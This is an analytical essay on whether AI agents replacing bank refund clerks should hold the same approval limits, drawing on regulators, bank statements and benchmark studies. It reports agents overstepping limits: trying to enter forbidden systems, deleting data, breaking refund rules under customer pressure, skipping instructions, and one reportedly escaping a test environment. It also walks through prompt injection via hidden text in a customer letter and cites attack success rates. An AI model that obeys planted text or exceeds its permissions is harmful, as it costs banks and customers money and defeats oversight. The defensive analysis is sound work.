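# Whether AI agents should get the same approval limits as the bank staff they replace

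## How staff approval limits work and what AI agents now do in banks

An approval limit, also called a signing limit, is the highest value that a person or system may approve alone. Banks set these limits for payments, refunds, fee waivers and loans. A clerk with a £5,000 refund limit can settle a £300 complaint without asking anyone. A £9,000 claim becomes a referral, a case that passes to a human approver because it exceeds a limit or meets some other trigger. Banks designed this system for people but are now moving part of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and carries them out through other systems, in this case the bank's own. When an agent takes over a clerk's work, the bank has to decide what limit to give it.

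### From the board to the clerk

Under delegated authority, a bank's board passes down the power to make commitments on the bank's behalf to named roles, with limits attached. Most public documents about delegated authority concern lending, and banks tend to keep their full schedules of these powers private. The disclosure page *Particular / Details about the Bank* from Bank of Baroda, a large nationalised bank in India, lists the "scheme of delegation of powers" among the papers that only staff may see.

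The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, sets out how the top of the approval chain should work in its principles, *General credit risk management* (2026). The board approves the bank's credit strategy and main credit policies, and reviews them at least once a year. Senior management writes the procedures and assigns responsibility for approving loans. The procedures must designate who has "absolute authority to approve credits". After that, board members should not override the process, so that their conflicts of interest do not affect it.

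The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a new lending booklet for its examiners in June 2026 with the bulletin *Credit Risk* (2026). The booklet describes several ways to hold lending authority. One officer may hold it alone, which is fast and makes clear who is accountable. A committee may hold it, which pools knowledge but slows decisions and makes accountability less clear. Or the bank may require a higher level of approval for larger loans. Exceptions to policy, the borrower's history and the risk rating also determine who must approve a loan. The OCC does not recommend one arrangement over the others, but it notes that boards generally review any commercial loan large enough to damage the bank if the borrower defaults.

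The table that states which role may approve which action, up to what value, is the approval matrix. A short public one is Repco Bank's *Delegation of Powers*, from an Indian lender. In millions of rupees, it runs as follows:

| Who may approve a loan | Up to |
| --- | --- |
| Chief general manager | 50 |
| Managing director | 75 |
| Credit committee | 200 |
| Management committee of the board | 300 |
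| Full board | anything above 300 |

The managing director may also set limits for other officers, at head office and in the branches, based on the expertise they have developed and the potential for more lending in their area. That potential has little to do with the officer's skill, so a branch in a growing town could get a higher limit because the bank wants more business there.

An approval limit lets staff act without asking first, but other people still look at the decision afterwards. At Bank of Baroda, every grade of officer has some lending power, and whoever approves a loan reports it to the next higher authority. Control officers and internal inspectors then monitor those reports.

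Some staff at the bottom of the matrix have no authority to approve requests. Under the *Fee Waiver Rules* (2022) of Quontic Bank, a US bank, a customer service specialist cannot waive any fee. The specialist sends the request to another department with a reason, and only certain supervisors and vice presidents can grant it. The specialist must not raise the customer's hopes, and must not refuse the request before checking with an approver. An AI agent that gathers the facts of a case and leaves the decision to a person has roughly the same job as this specialist.

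Besides limiting the size of the transactions staff can approve, banks use maker-checker, which requires one party to prepare a transaction and a different one to approve it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk executive at Citi, defends the rule because everybody eventually makes a mistake, however clever or well trained, and a second person may catch it. The OCC is also concerned about influence and dishonesty. It wants banks to stop a loan officer with lending authority from paying out the money or making the accounting entries, and it notes that the staff who do those jobs typically do not report to lending managers. The matrix combines the two controls by showing who is senior enough to be the checker. Where a clerk may approve a refund alone, the bank has in effect judged the sum too small to be worth a second person's time.

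### What a bank relies on when it grants a limit

A £5,000 limit makes sense only if the clerk who holds it meets several conditions that the matrix doesn't list, including adequate training. The Basel Committee says, "Approval authorities should be commensurate with the expertise of the individuals involved". The OCC tells examiners to check how often a bank trains its lending staff and whether the training fits each employee's function. It also warns that a lender who can approve loans alone may lack the ethics, knowledge or experience that this authority requires.

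The bank also relies on staff judgment, because written rules don't cover every case. Bank of Baroda leaves a loan decision to the "absolute discretion" of the officer authorized to make it, after that officer has considered the facts of the case. The OCC is more cautious and asks examiners to look for policy wording that gives loan officers significant discretion. Its example is a rule that a business must have a "reasonable" operating history, which is much less clear than a rule that sets a number of profitable years. Refund work often requires similar judgments. A clerk has to decide whether a customer's story is credible, and two good clerks will sometimes disagree.

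A bank can also raise or cut a clerk's limit based on that clerk's record. The Basel Committee asks for an audit trail that identifies the individuals or committees behind each credit decision, and for reports that let the board and senior management evaluate how approval officers perform. Over months and years, this gives the bank evidence about a particular person.

The bank can use the same record to discipline the clerk. Bank of Baroda has had conduct regulations and separate discipline regulations for its officers since 1976. Banks often hold a deposited cheque for some days before the customer may draw on it. According to a test copy of a staff help site from Capital City Bank, in the United States, an employee who approves a waiver of this hold faces a financial penalty if the cheque comes back unpaid and the bank loses money. The penalty gives employees a reason to check carefully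 before they approve a waiver. Other incentives can make staff less careful. The OCC warns that loan officers whose pay depends on volume may let quality slip to meet their targets.

The speed at which people work also limits how much they can approve. Someone who reads a complaint, looks up the account and writes a decision gets through perhaps a few dozen cases a day. Multiplying that number by the value limit gives a daily ceiling on what one clerk can approve, rightly or wrongly, although nobody at the bank set it. The limits banks do set on totals are mostly meant to stop them from lending too much in one place. The Basel Committee, for example, asks for exposure limits on single borrowers, connected groups of borrowers, industries and regions. Those limits would not catch someone who wrongly approved 5,000 small refunds to unconnected customers in an afternoon, though no clerk could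 work that fast.

### What AI agents do in banks in late 2026

Many banks already let scoring systems grant credit cards and car loans without a person, under criteria that management approves. With an AI agent, nobody writes out all the steps in advance. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte say agents differ from other AI models in three ways: they work out their own approach to a goal, they connect to tools, data and other agents, and they act with little or no supervision. *Agentic AI and Banks*, from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, describes the difference as one between automation, which speeds up work, and delegation, which requires the bank to decide which responsibilities it can hand to software and under what conditions.

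A refund has three stages. Someone prepares the case, someone approves it, and a person or system moves the money. An approval limit applies only to the approval stage, so an agent doesn't need one if it only drafts recommendations or sends payments that a person has approved.

Most of the agent work that banks describe in public is preparation. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with the AI model Claude. It also describes an agent for anti-money-laundering investigations from the technology company FIS and Amalgamated Bank, which expect it to cut the time per case by about 98%. In lending, according to PYMNTS, an agent could collect missing documents, spot inconsistencies and get the file ready for final review. In fraud work, it could assemble account histories and recommend next steps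 before a person looks at the case.

BNY, a US bank, offers the most detailed example. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails overnight, New York time, about a transfer that has not settled, an agent can read the email, pull the records and draft a reply, which a human manager reviews before it goes out. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes this case and reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. The story comes from a Microsoft case study. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm* shows that the company supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools, so it has an interest in presenting the story favorably.

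Agents have also begun to execute transactions. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reports that agents at the Swiss bank UBS generate thousands of alerts a day for financial advisers, for instance about an annuity that will soon mature. Once an adviser approves a transaction, the agents can carry out the trade or money transfer, so the authority to move money stays with the adviser. Morgan Stanley's head of AI for wealth management similarly told reporters that human oversight would continue at all times and that agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

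A "digital employee" at BNY can be a bundle of agents that runs autonomously or semi-autonomously, whereas an ordinary agent performs one specific task, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). The bank had just over 100 digital employees in October 2025 and roughly 140 by the spring of 2026, PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* reported. They support payment validation, trade settlement and data analysis, according to The Asian Banker's *BNY posts record results*. The chief executive, Robin Vince, described one nicknamed Payment Pete, which has a login and can operate in the bank's systems. A human manager trains it, checks its work and gives it something like a performance review. Vince, as Almazora quotes him, does not say whether Payment Pete may approve anything alone, or up to what sum.

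Permission to use a system is separate from an approval limit. Banks already have to ensure that each employee can reach only the data and systems the job requires. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America operations executive who now advises banks, told American Banker in 2025 that they must now map the same entitlements for agents (*Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*). An entitlement lets an agent open the refund screen but does not set how many refunds the agent may enter there or how large they may be.

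Chabria had at that point seen no bank agent that ran without direct human supervision. Every agent had a job scope, and its managers certified very often that it was performing as expected. But one of the banks Chabria works with was considering agents for "four eyes" checks, in which two people review and approve an action such as a high-value payment. If an agent's consent counted as one of the two, the agent would have full approval power, as the checker in maker-checker does. Banks also have a commercial reason to reduce human supervision. Goss and colleagues argue that having a human at every step could cancel the efficiency gains that made the bank want the agent.

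It is unclear how far banks have adopted AI agents. A June 2026 KPMG survey, cited by Almazora, found 51% of banks piloting them, but a pilot can mean almost anything. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking claims of adoption with "a pinch of salt" because nobody has a clear definition. Agents also have not visibly replaced back-office staff on a large scale yet. According to NASCUS's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026), BNY's finance chief, Dermot McDonogh, told analysts in January 2026 that the bank's headcount had fallen slightly but that AI had almost nothing to do with it so far. An agent that takes over a whole department's signing authority is therefore still mostly a prospect, and banks would do well to set its limit before they deploy one.

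### An invented refund department

In this invented example, a bank has 40 refund clerks who each decide 25 cases a day, or 1,000 in total. Each clerk may approve a refund of up to £5,000 without anyone else's approval, and the average case is worth £400. The bank then replaces all 40 clerks with one AI agent.

On an ordinary day customers ask for £400,000 in refunds, or £10,000 per clerk. Each clerk can approve at most £125,000 a day, which is 25 refunds at the £5,000 limit. The department would reach its maximum of £5 million only if all 40 clerks did this on the same day.

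If the agent takes over the £5,000 limit and the same 1,000 cases, one holder can approve that £5 million. The number of cases could also rise above 1,000, because it would no longer be limited by how fast 40 people can work, only by how many claims arrive. Barclays' 120,000 emails a day give some idea of how much software can process, though reading an email is less work than deciding a refund.

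The bank has three possible answers:

- It can give the agent the same £5,000 limit that each clerk had.
- It can give the agent a lower limit, or none, and have people approve everything above it.
- It can control the agent mainly by a different kind of limit, such as a cumulative cap on the total value or number of approvals within a period across all copies of the agent, or a repetition limit that stops the agent after a set number of actions of the same kind until a person restarts it.

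## The case for giving agents the same limits

A wrong £5,000 refund costs the bank £5,000 whether a clerk or an AI agent approved it. When the bank set the clerk's approval limit at £5,000, it decided how much it was willing to lose on one decision that nobody else had checked, and replacing the clerk doesn't change that amount. A bank that wants a lower limit for the agent therefore needs some evidence that the agent decides worse, and the fact that it is software is not evidence of that. Disciplining a clerk doesn't recover the money, so the bank's inability to punish an agent doesn't make the loss any larger.

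The argument also fits how banks set approval limits, which is by job rather than by individual ability. In the invented refund department, all 40 clerks have the same £5,000 limit, although some are surely better than others and one may have finished training last week. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than the weakest clerk would seem to qualify for the same limit.

Banks base approval limits on the holder's expertise as well as the role. A supporter of equal limits can accept this. The agent would start with the same limit as a newly trained clerk, and the bank would raise or cut it based on the agent's record.

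Unequal limits would be hard to explain to customers. Suppose two people each claim £3,000 for the same fault, and the claims are equally risky. A clerk handles the first claim and pays it at once, but the second goes to an agent with a £500 limit, so that customer waits two days for a human approver to open the file.

### Using the controls that banks already have

With equal limits, a bank would also not need to build a second system of control. The agent would have its own identifier and record its approvals in the same log as the clerks. It would refer a £9,000 claim to the same supervisor, and inspectors would sample its cases along with everyone else's.

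Banking groups made a broader version of this point in the summer of 2026, in comments on draft AI guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large financial firms, wanted the FSB to make clear that using AI to replace a process "should not automatically create an assumption of increased risk". It also wanted banks to rely on their existing risk frameworks where those are adequate. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a joint letter to the FSB from the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers, asked regulators not to treat AI as a risk in itself. It reported that some institutions give each agent its own identity and manage it much like a human user, with role-based access, set permissions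 and performance monitoring.

These groups represent banks and have an interest in lighter rules. They were also writing about regulation in general, so a bank that uses their argument to justify a £5,000 limit for a refund agent has to explain why it applies to approval limits.

Banks would need to add to their existing controls. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* describes agents as acting "under delegated, scoped authority", which is close to how a bank would describe a clerk. But an agent can call on other software, including other agents, for part of the work. JPMorgan therefore suggests records that let the bank reconstruct who authorized an action, within what scope, and how the authority passed from one step to the next. Ramasamy S, who responded to the FSB as an individual, proposed that any sub-agent created during a task should inherit the limits of the agent that created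 it. Otherwise an agent with a £5,000 limit could hand a £9,000 claim to a sub-agent with no limit. An ordinary approval matrix has no rule for this because clerks can't create new clerks.

Agents also lack some human weaknesses. An agent that starts each case afresh is no more tired at the 900th refund than at the first. It has no bills to pay or relatives to favor, so it has no personal reason to steal. It isn't paid by volume, although a bank could create the same pressure by instructing it to close as many complaints as possible. If the bank's systems write the log automatically, the agent can't leave out entries when the queue is long.

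An agent may still steal for somebody else. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer, which found that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An outsider who wants a clerk's help has to bribe, threaten or deceive the clerk, but an agent might help simply because it mistakes a sentence hidden in a complaint letter for an instruction. Because of this kind of attack, called prompt injection, ordinary honesty protects the bank less in an agent than in a clerk.

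### The FSB and "synthetic employees"

For about four months, international guidance included the idea that a bank should handle agents roughly as it handles staff. On 10 June 2026 the FSB published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), with a long list of steps for overseeing generative AI and AI agents. In the last step, the FSB suggested that banks adapt their human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees".

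The list doesn't define the phrase. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* took it to refer to identity, access rights and responsibilities. On that reading, an agent would get something like a staff number, a job scope and a manager, as BNY's digital employees already have, but the size of its approval limit would be a separate matter.

In the same list, the FSB suggested controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. These included human approval or dual authorisation (consent from two parties) above an unspecified value, audit trails, and having a person execute payments rather than giving the agent direct access to the payment system.

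These controls are consistent with the idea of a synthetic employee, because staff already work under similar ones, such as approval limits and the separation of approving from paying. A bank could follow both of the FSB's suggestions by giving the agent the clerk's £5,000 limit and sending anything larger to a person, but a £50 limit would satisfy them equally well.

Elsewhere in the draft, however, the FSB recommended access controls that grant and withdraw an agent's permissions in real time, depending on context, because the controls banks use for human users have limitations when applied to agents.

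The consultation closed on 22 July. The FSB (2026) lists about 120 responses, from the Bank of Russia, Visa and UBS to small American banks and private individuals. JPMorgan Chase and GFMA both objected to "framing" agents as synthetic employees. They granted that some controls on agents may resemble controls on employees, but asked that firms focus instead on accountability, on being able to trace or attribute what an agent did, and on risk-based oversight. Their wording is so similar that the two responses should probably count as one objection on this point. JPMorgan also told the FSB that it supported many of the trade associations' comments.

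JPMorgan objected to the label but did not ask for lower limits. It suggested "escalation boundaries", the points at which an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or hand over to a person. It wanted banks to set them according to an action's consequences, sensitivity and outside effects, and whether the bank can reverse it. Value is only one part of that, because a bank can usually recover £5,000 credited to an account on its own books but may never recover £5,000 sent abroad. The same is true when a clerk sends the money, so a bank persuaded by JPMorgan's list might want to redraw the clerk's limit as well.

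According to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, some banks already managed agents much like human users, which is roughly what TechInformed took the label to mean.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, reports that the FSB removed the line about synthetic employees and instead told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB also called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

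The FSB said it toughened the wording because of the comments it had received, growing interest in agents among financial firms and the technology's distinct risks. Policymakers had already been given another reason to be nervous in July, when, according to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The FSB and the banks reached the same conclusion for different reasons. JPMorgan and GFMA thought the label drew attention away from the controls. The FSB's new sentence is about how agents arrive at their actions, and it weakens the case for equal limits more. A £5,000 limit relies on its holder understanding what refunds are for. A clerk told to reduce the number of open complaints will not simply pay everyone who complains, but an agent might, and each payment could be below £5,000.

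The final report still allows equal limits. A risk-based trigger can be a sum of money, and if a bank finds its agent and clerks equally risky, the same sum would suit both. The practices are also voluntary. DIGIT reports that the FSB describes them as a flexible framework, which firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks.

### How good the staff are

Even for a bank that is unsure, a lower limit is unsafe if the agent decides better than the people who receive its referrals.

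To illustrate this with more made-up numbers, suppose that none of the invented department's 1,000 claims a day exceeds £5,000. Of these, 900 are for £1,000 or less and total £180,000, while the other 100 are larger and total £220,000. People wrongly pay out 2% of the money claimed, on large and small claims alike. The table shows how much would be wrongly paid out per day by a good agent, with an error rate of 1%, and by a poor one, with an error rate of 3%.

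| Who decides | Good agent (1%) | Poor agent (3%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks decide everything | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Agent decides everything, with the clerks' £5,000 limit | £4,000 | £12,000 |
| Agent decides up to £1,000, people decide the rest | £6,200 | £9,800 |

Compared with equal limits, the lower limit costs the bank £2,200 a day more with the good agent and saves it £2,200 a day with the poor one, before the cost of paying staff to handle the referrals. In both cases the difference is the value of the referred claims (£220,000) multiplied by the gap between the two error rates (one percentage point). If people and the agent err equally often, the lower limit doesn't reduce wrong payments, and the bank gains nothing from paying reviewers.

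These figures are daily averages, so they don't show the chance of correlated errors, where an agent repeats the same mistake across a whole day's queue. They also depend on the bank knowing both error rates. The human rate may be hard to find out, because a customer will probably complain if a clerk refuses a valid claim but has little reason to call about getting £300 too much.

A bank can avoid some of this by testing the agent and the clerks on the same cases. The FSB draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and compared it with the existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently do better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed it and kept the old one. A bank that applied the same rule to refunds would give the agent the clerks' limit only once the agent had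 matched the clerks, and would give the clerks no credit for being human.

### Three mistakes at Citigroup

Supporters of equal limits can point out that human approval sometimes fails badly. Three well-known cases come from Citigroup, one of the largest banks in the United States.

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them nearly $900 million instead, most of it the bank's own money. According to a 2021 ruling by Judge Jesse Furman, three people had to approve the payment: a maker and a checker at an outsourcing company in India, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. To keep the loan principal in an internal account, they had to fill in three fields in the bank's loan software. They filled in only one, which all three believed was enough. A warning that funds would leave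 the bank did not stop them, because they expected the interest to leave. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Furman allowed them to keep it, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2022.

In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business tried to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the number into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the notices that British regulators published in 2024, Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The main safeguard at the trader's desk was a pop-up containing 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override the whole list without reading it. The regulators fined Citigroup a total of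 £61.6 million.

In the largest case, in April 2024, Citigroup staff credited $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280, the Financial Times reported the following February. They were working in a rarely used backup system that prefilled the amount field with 15 zeros, which the employee entering the payment failed to delete. A second employee, whose job was to check the payment, let it through. A third noticed the problem 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it some hours later. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that other controls would have prevented that anyway. The newspaper also reported that the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023.

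These cases make it hard to maintain that approval by one person, or even three, is a high standard in itself. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would meet a higher one. Ten near misses in a year doesn't give an error rate, because the number of payments that staff handled correctly is missing. The cases are also famous because the sums were absurd, so they show little about how often a trained clerk misjudges a £400 refund.

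Citigroup's staff also judged correctly whether to pay, but they entered instructions in the loan software that didn't match what they intended. An agent using the same software would have faced the same three fields. We can't tell from the human failures whether it would have read the manual and all 711 warnings or filled in one field and reported success.

The Revlon approvers also did not know what they were approving. They had agreed to a payment of $7.8 million, and the software sent more than a hundred times as much. *Response to Consultation*, by the company Design Pty, identifies a related gap in the FSB draft, which treats human approval as a control without addressing how an approval comes about, what evidence it leaves or how anyone can verify it later. An approval limit has the same weakness if it depends on what the approver believes the amount to be, since anyone at Citibank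 with authority for $7.8 million could have approved the Revlon payment in good conscience.

A ceiling that the bank's systems apply to the actual amount is much harder to get past by accident. A block of this kind stopped $255 billion in the 2022 case, while the warnings that a person could dismiss stopped nothing. Even a very high ceiling would have caught the error in the 2024 case, because $81 trillion is more than thirty times Citigroup's total assets.

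The Citigroup cases favour equal treatment to the extent that a bank could put the same hard ceiling on clerks and agents, but they don't show that the clerks' present limit is the right one to copy. If the £5,000 limit works only because a clerk handles 25 cases a day and a colleague usually notices anything odd, an agent that decides all 1,000 cases would have the same limit without either protection.

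## The case for lower limits or no signing authority

A bank can give an AI agent less authority than a clerk in three ways. The strictest is to give the agent no authority to approve refunds. It reads the claim, checks the account and recommends a decision, and a person approves every refund, even one for £20. Most of the agents that banks describe in public already work roughly like this, and so do Quontic Bank's customer service specialists when they handle fee waivers.

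A bank could instead give the agent a fraction of the clerk's limit, say £500 instead of £5,000. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a support agent that could refund up to $500 without approval. When a customer asked for $899 back, the agent correctly opened a ticket for a billing administrator. But it also skipped a script in its role instructions for talking customers out of a refund, because it judged that the script looked like an attack. Since the agent followed only some of its instructions, a bank should not rely on an agent to respect its limit.

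In the third version, which resembles probation, the agent starts with a very low limit, below even a new clerk's, and the bank raises it as the agent's record grows. Tim Joslyn of the payments company Paymentology takes this general view in PYMNTS's *Paymentology Says AI Agents Must Earn the Right to Move Money* (2026), arguing that people did more than press "confirm". Paymentology has a commercial interest in how banks control payments.

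Probation is more complicated for an agent than for a clerk. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, told Daly (*Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, 2026) that a company should reassess its controls whenever it updates an agent's model, changes its prompt, connects a new tool or broadens its mandate. An agent that has finished probation could therefore have to repeat it after any of these changes.

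### The burden of proof and least privilege

Supporters of lower limits want the bank to show that an agent decides well, because the bank is handing over authority, while supporters of equal limits want evidence that the agent decides worse than a clerk. A bank doesn't have to prove that a job applicant is incompetent before refusing that person a £5,000 limit. The Basel Committee's rule that authority should match expertise also supports lower limits, since a bank can't apply the rule without knowing how good the agent is.

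An unnecessary referral also does less harm than a wrong decision by the agent, because it only takes some staff time and makes the customer wait, whereas a wrong decision may lose the bank the whole sum. But in the earlier example, a £1,000 limit cost the bank £2,200 a day when the agent was better than the staff. A bank that never checks whether its agent is better would keep losing that money, so the burden of proof is a better argument for setting a low limit at first than for keeping it.

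Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for computer security in 1975, every program and user should have only the authority the job requires. In the invented refund department, 900 of the 1,000 daily claims are for £1,000 or less, so an agent that handles routine claims needs a limit of £1,000. Giving it a clerk's £5,000 limit would seldom help the bank, but would let anyone who took control of the agent approve larger refunds. Under the same principle, the agent would be unable to change a customer's address or send a refund to any account except the one that made the original payment.

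Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege covers human users as well, so a bank that follows it might have to cut the clerks' limit too. Banks let clerks keep some authority they don't use, partly because granting and withdrawing permission for each case would be tedious. The bank's systems could allow an agent to make a single refund of a set amount to one account, then cancel the permission a second later.

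### Prompt injection in a refund case

Suppose a customer claims a £300 refund and attaches a letter. The customer has written near the end, in pale type that a person would probably skip, that a supervisor already agreed to £4,900 and that the system should pay it immediately to a new account.

The agent has to read the letter to decide the claim, so its language model receives the letter as text, along with the bank's instructions and the account records. Developers train models to follow the bank's instructions and treat the rest as material to examine, but this is a learned tendency rather than a barrier in the software, and it sometimes fails. If it fails here, the agent enters a refund of £4,900. With a clerk's limit of £5,000, the payment needs no referral and appears in the log as an ordinary approval.

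A £500 limit enforced by the bank's systems would stop that payment, though a customer who guessed the limit could ask for £490. An agent that only prepares cases can't pay anything, but it may still tell the reviewer that a supervisor has agreed, which the reviewer then has to check.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a support ticket contains a customer's comment saying that a staff member had already agreed to a full refund and a discount. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, ranks injection through documents as the most urgent kind of prompt injection in the sector, because the attacker only has to get a document to the agent and never needs to talk to it. A refund department is exposed to this because it takes in customers' documents all day.

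### How often manipulation succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They planted text in something an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For agents that used tools in areas such as shopping and finance, it was 4.8%.

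Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A fraudster writing to a bank would know much less, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But a fraudster can try repeatedly. If the bank didn't notice the earlier attempts, 100 independent attempts with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

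*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them from 2025, on 31 simulated financial tasks with working databases. Across 856 attacks, the average success rate ranged from 6.7% against the most resistant model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to 50% against the least resistant, Qwen3-Max. In payment and settlement tasks, the range was 6.2% to 41.1%. Only 214 of the attacks were prompt injection in the strict sense. The others used methods such as role play, false authority and emotional appeals, so the figures measure manipulation in general.

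Most of the models were easier to manipulate in insurance work than in lending. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because lending has explicit numerical thresholds, while insurance leaves room for exceptions and urgent pleas. Refund decisions are probably more like insurance claims than loan applications in this respect, which is a reason to start a refund agent with a lower approval limit than a lending agent.

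*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested an agent with real email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. It ran 169 attacks on each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Email attacks worked 2% to 20% of the time. Every group chat attack worked on every model, at least partly because the agent's software passed group messages to the model as if they came from its own user. A bank could have the same problem even with a perfectly good model if it connected the model to its messaging systems carelessly.

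The test closest to a bank's payment agent, and the one with the newest models, produced the lowest rate. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a contest in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into paying a forbidden recipient, then replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. When the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models on their own paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%. One trick, a forged message that looked like the result of the bank's own recipient check, accounted for 112 of the 140. It worked on seven models, but not on Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

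When separate software checked each payment against a list of recipients, a value cap and other rules, no forbidden recipient received money in 69,297 runs. Uchibeke's company developed the check. The attackers typed their messages to the agent directly, so the test does not show how these models respond to text hidden in a document.

A refund department has another reason not to rely on the 0.2%. Uchibeke looked at where the money went, not whether the person asking for it was entitled to it. In refund fraud, the thief is often the customer, whose account is on the list. A recipient check that stops £4,900 from going to a stranger would still let it go to a dishonest account holder. A value limit would at least reduce what that customer could get from one claim.

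Tests on refunds in online shops give some idea of how agents handle customers who press them to break a rule. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), agents had a written rule to send refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already had. A simulated customer demanded the money through PayPal and threatened to complain, and agents running on leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule. When separate software enforced the rule, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

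*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated customers who claimed urgency, authority or an earlier approval, and who changed tactics when the agent resisted. The failure rate rose by about 17% if the customer had first made an honest, unrelated request. Two defences reduced failures by only 8% to 9% on average. Some of the failures cost the shop nothing, because *TACT-Bench* also counted as failures the cases in which the agent resisted the attack but didn't complete the legitimate part of the request.

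These rates run from 0.2% to 50%, depending on the model, the attack and what the researchers counted as success, so a bank can't derive a limit of £500 or £1,000 from them. They are clearer evidence for enforcement outside the model than for any particular sum. Zhao and colleagues cut the success rate to zero in the one model they retested by filtering what the agent read and checking each action before it happened, but they had designed this defence for the attacks in their own test. It interrupted only 9 of 899 actions in ordinary work.

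### What large US banks decided about customers' agents

In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside AI agents, which work for the customer rather than the bank, could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). One such agent is Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September. Schwab was blocking it dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorized services read account balances. Daly says Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley also restrict or block such agents.

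The banks' main security problem was that they couldn't tell what the customer had authorized. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* explains that many customers had given an agent their username and password. The bank had never vetted the agent. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that JPMorgan spoke of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America said that it would keep its restriction until it had worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorizes, and that a human should approve money leaving an account.

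Bank of America was talking about software that it didn't choose and can't inspect, although its view, taken literally, would rule out giving any approval limit to an agent that sends money out. The bank can test its own agent before use, give it a separate identity, log what it does and withdraw its permissions. It also knows who is likely to bear the loss if its own agent pays the wrong person. The human the bank had in mind was presumably the customer, whose money it is, rather than an employee checking a refund.

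The banks also had money at stake. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which warned that AI assistants could move idle cash to accounts that pay more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash sweep, a service that moves idle balances to where they earn more. So the October restrictions are weak evidence that these banks distrust AI agents as such. Still, Bank of America also wants to avoid cases in which customers can't trace money that an agent has moved, and a bank could lose track of a payment by its own agent too.

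### Staff fall for fraud too

Outsiders also deceive human staff. Between 2013 and 2015 Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, used a company with the same name as a real hardware supplier to send forged invoices to Google and Facebook, and collected more than $100 million. Companies let their accountants keep signing authority despite this kind of fraud. None of the tests described above put human clerks through the same attacks, so we don't know whether a clerk would do better than the agents.

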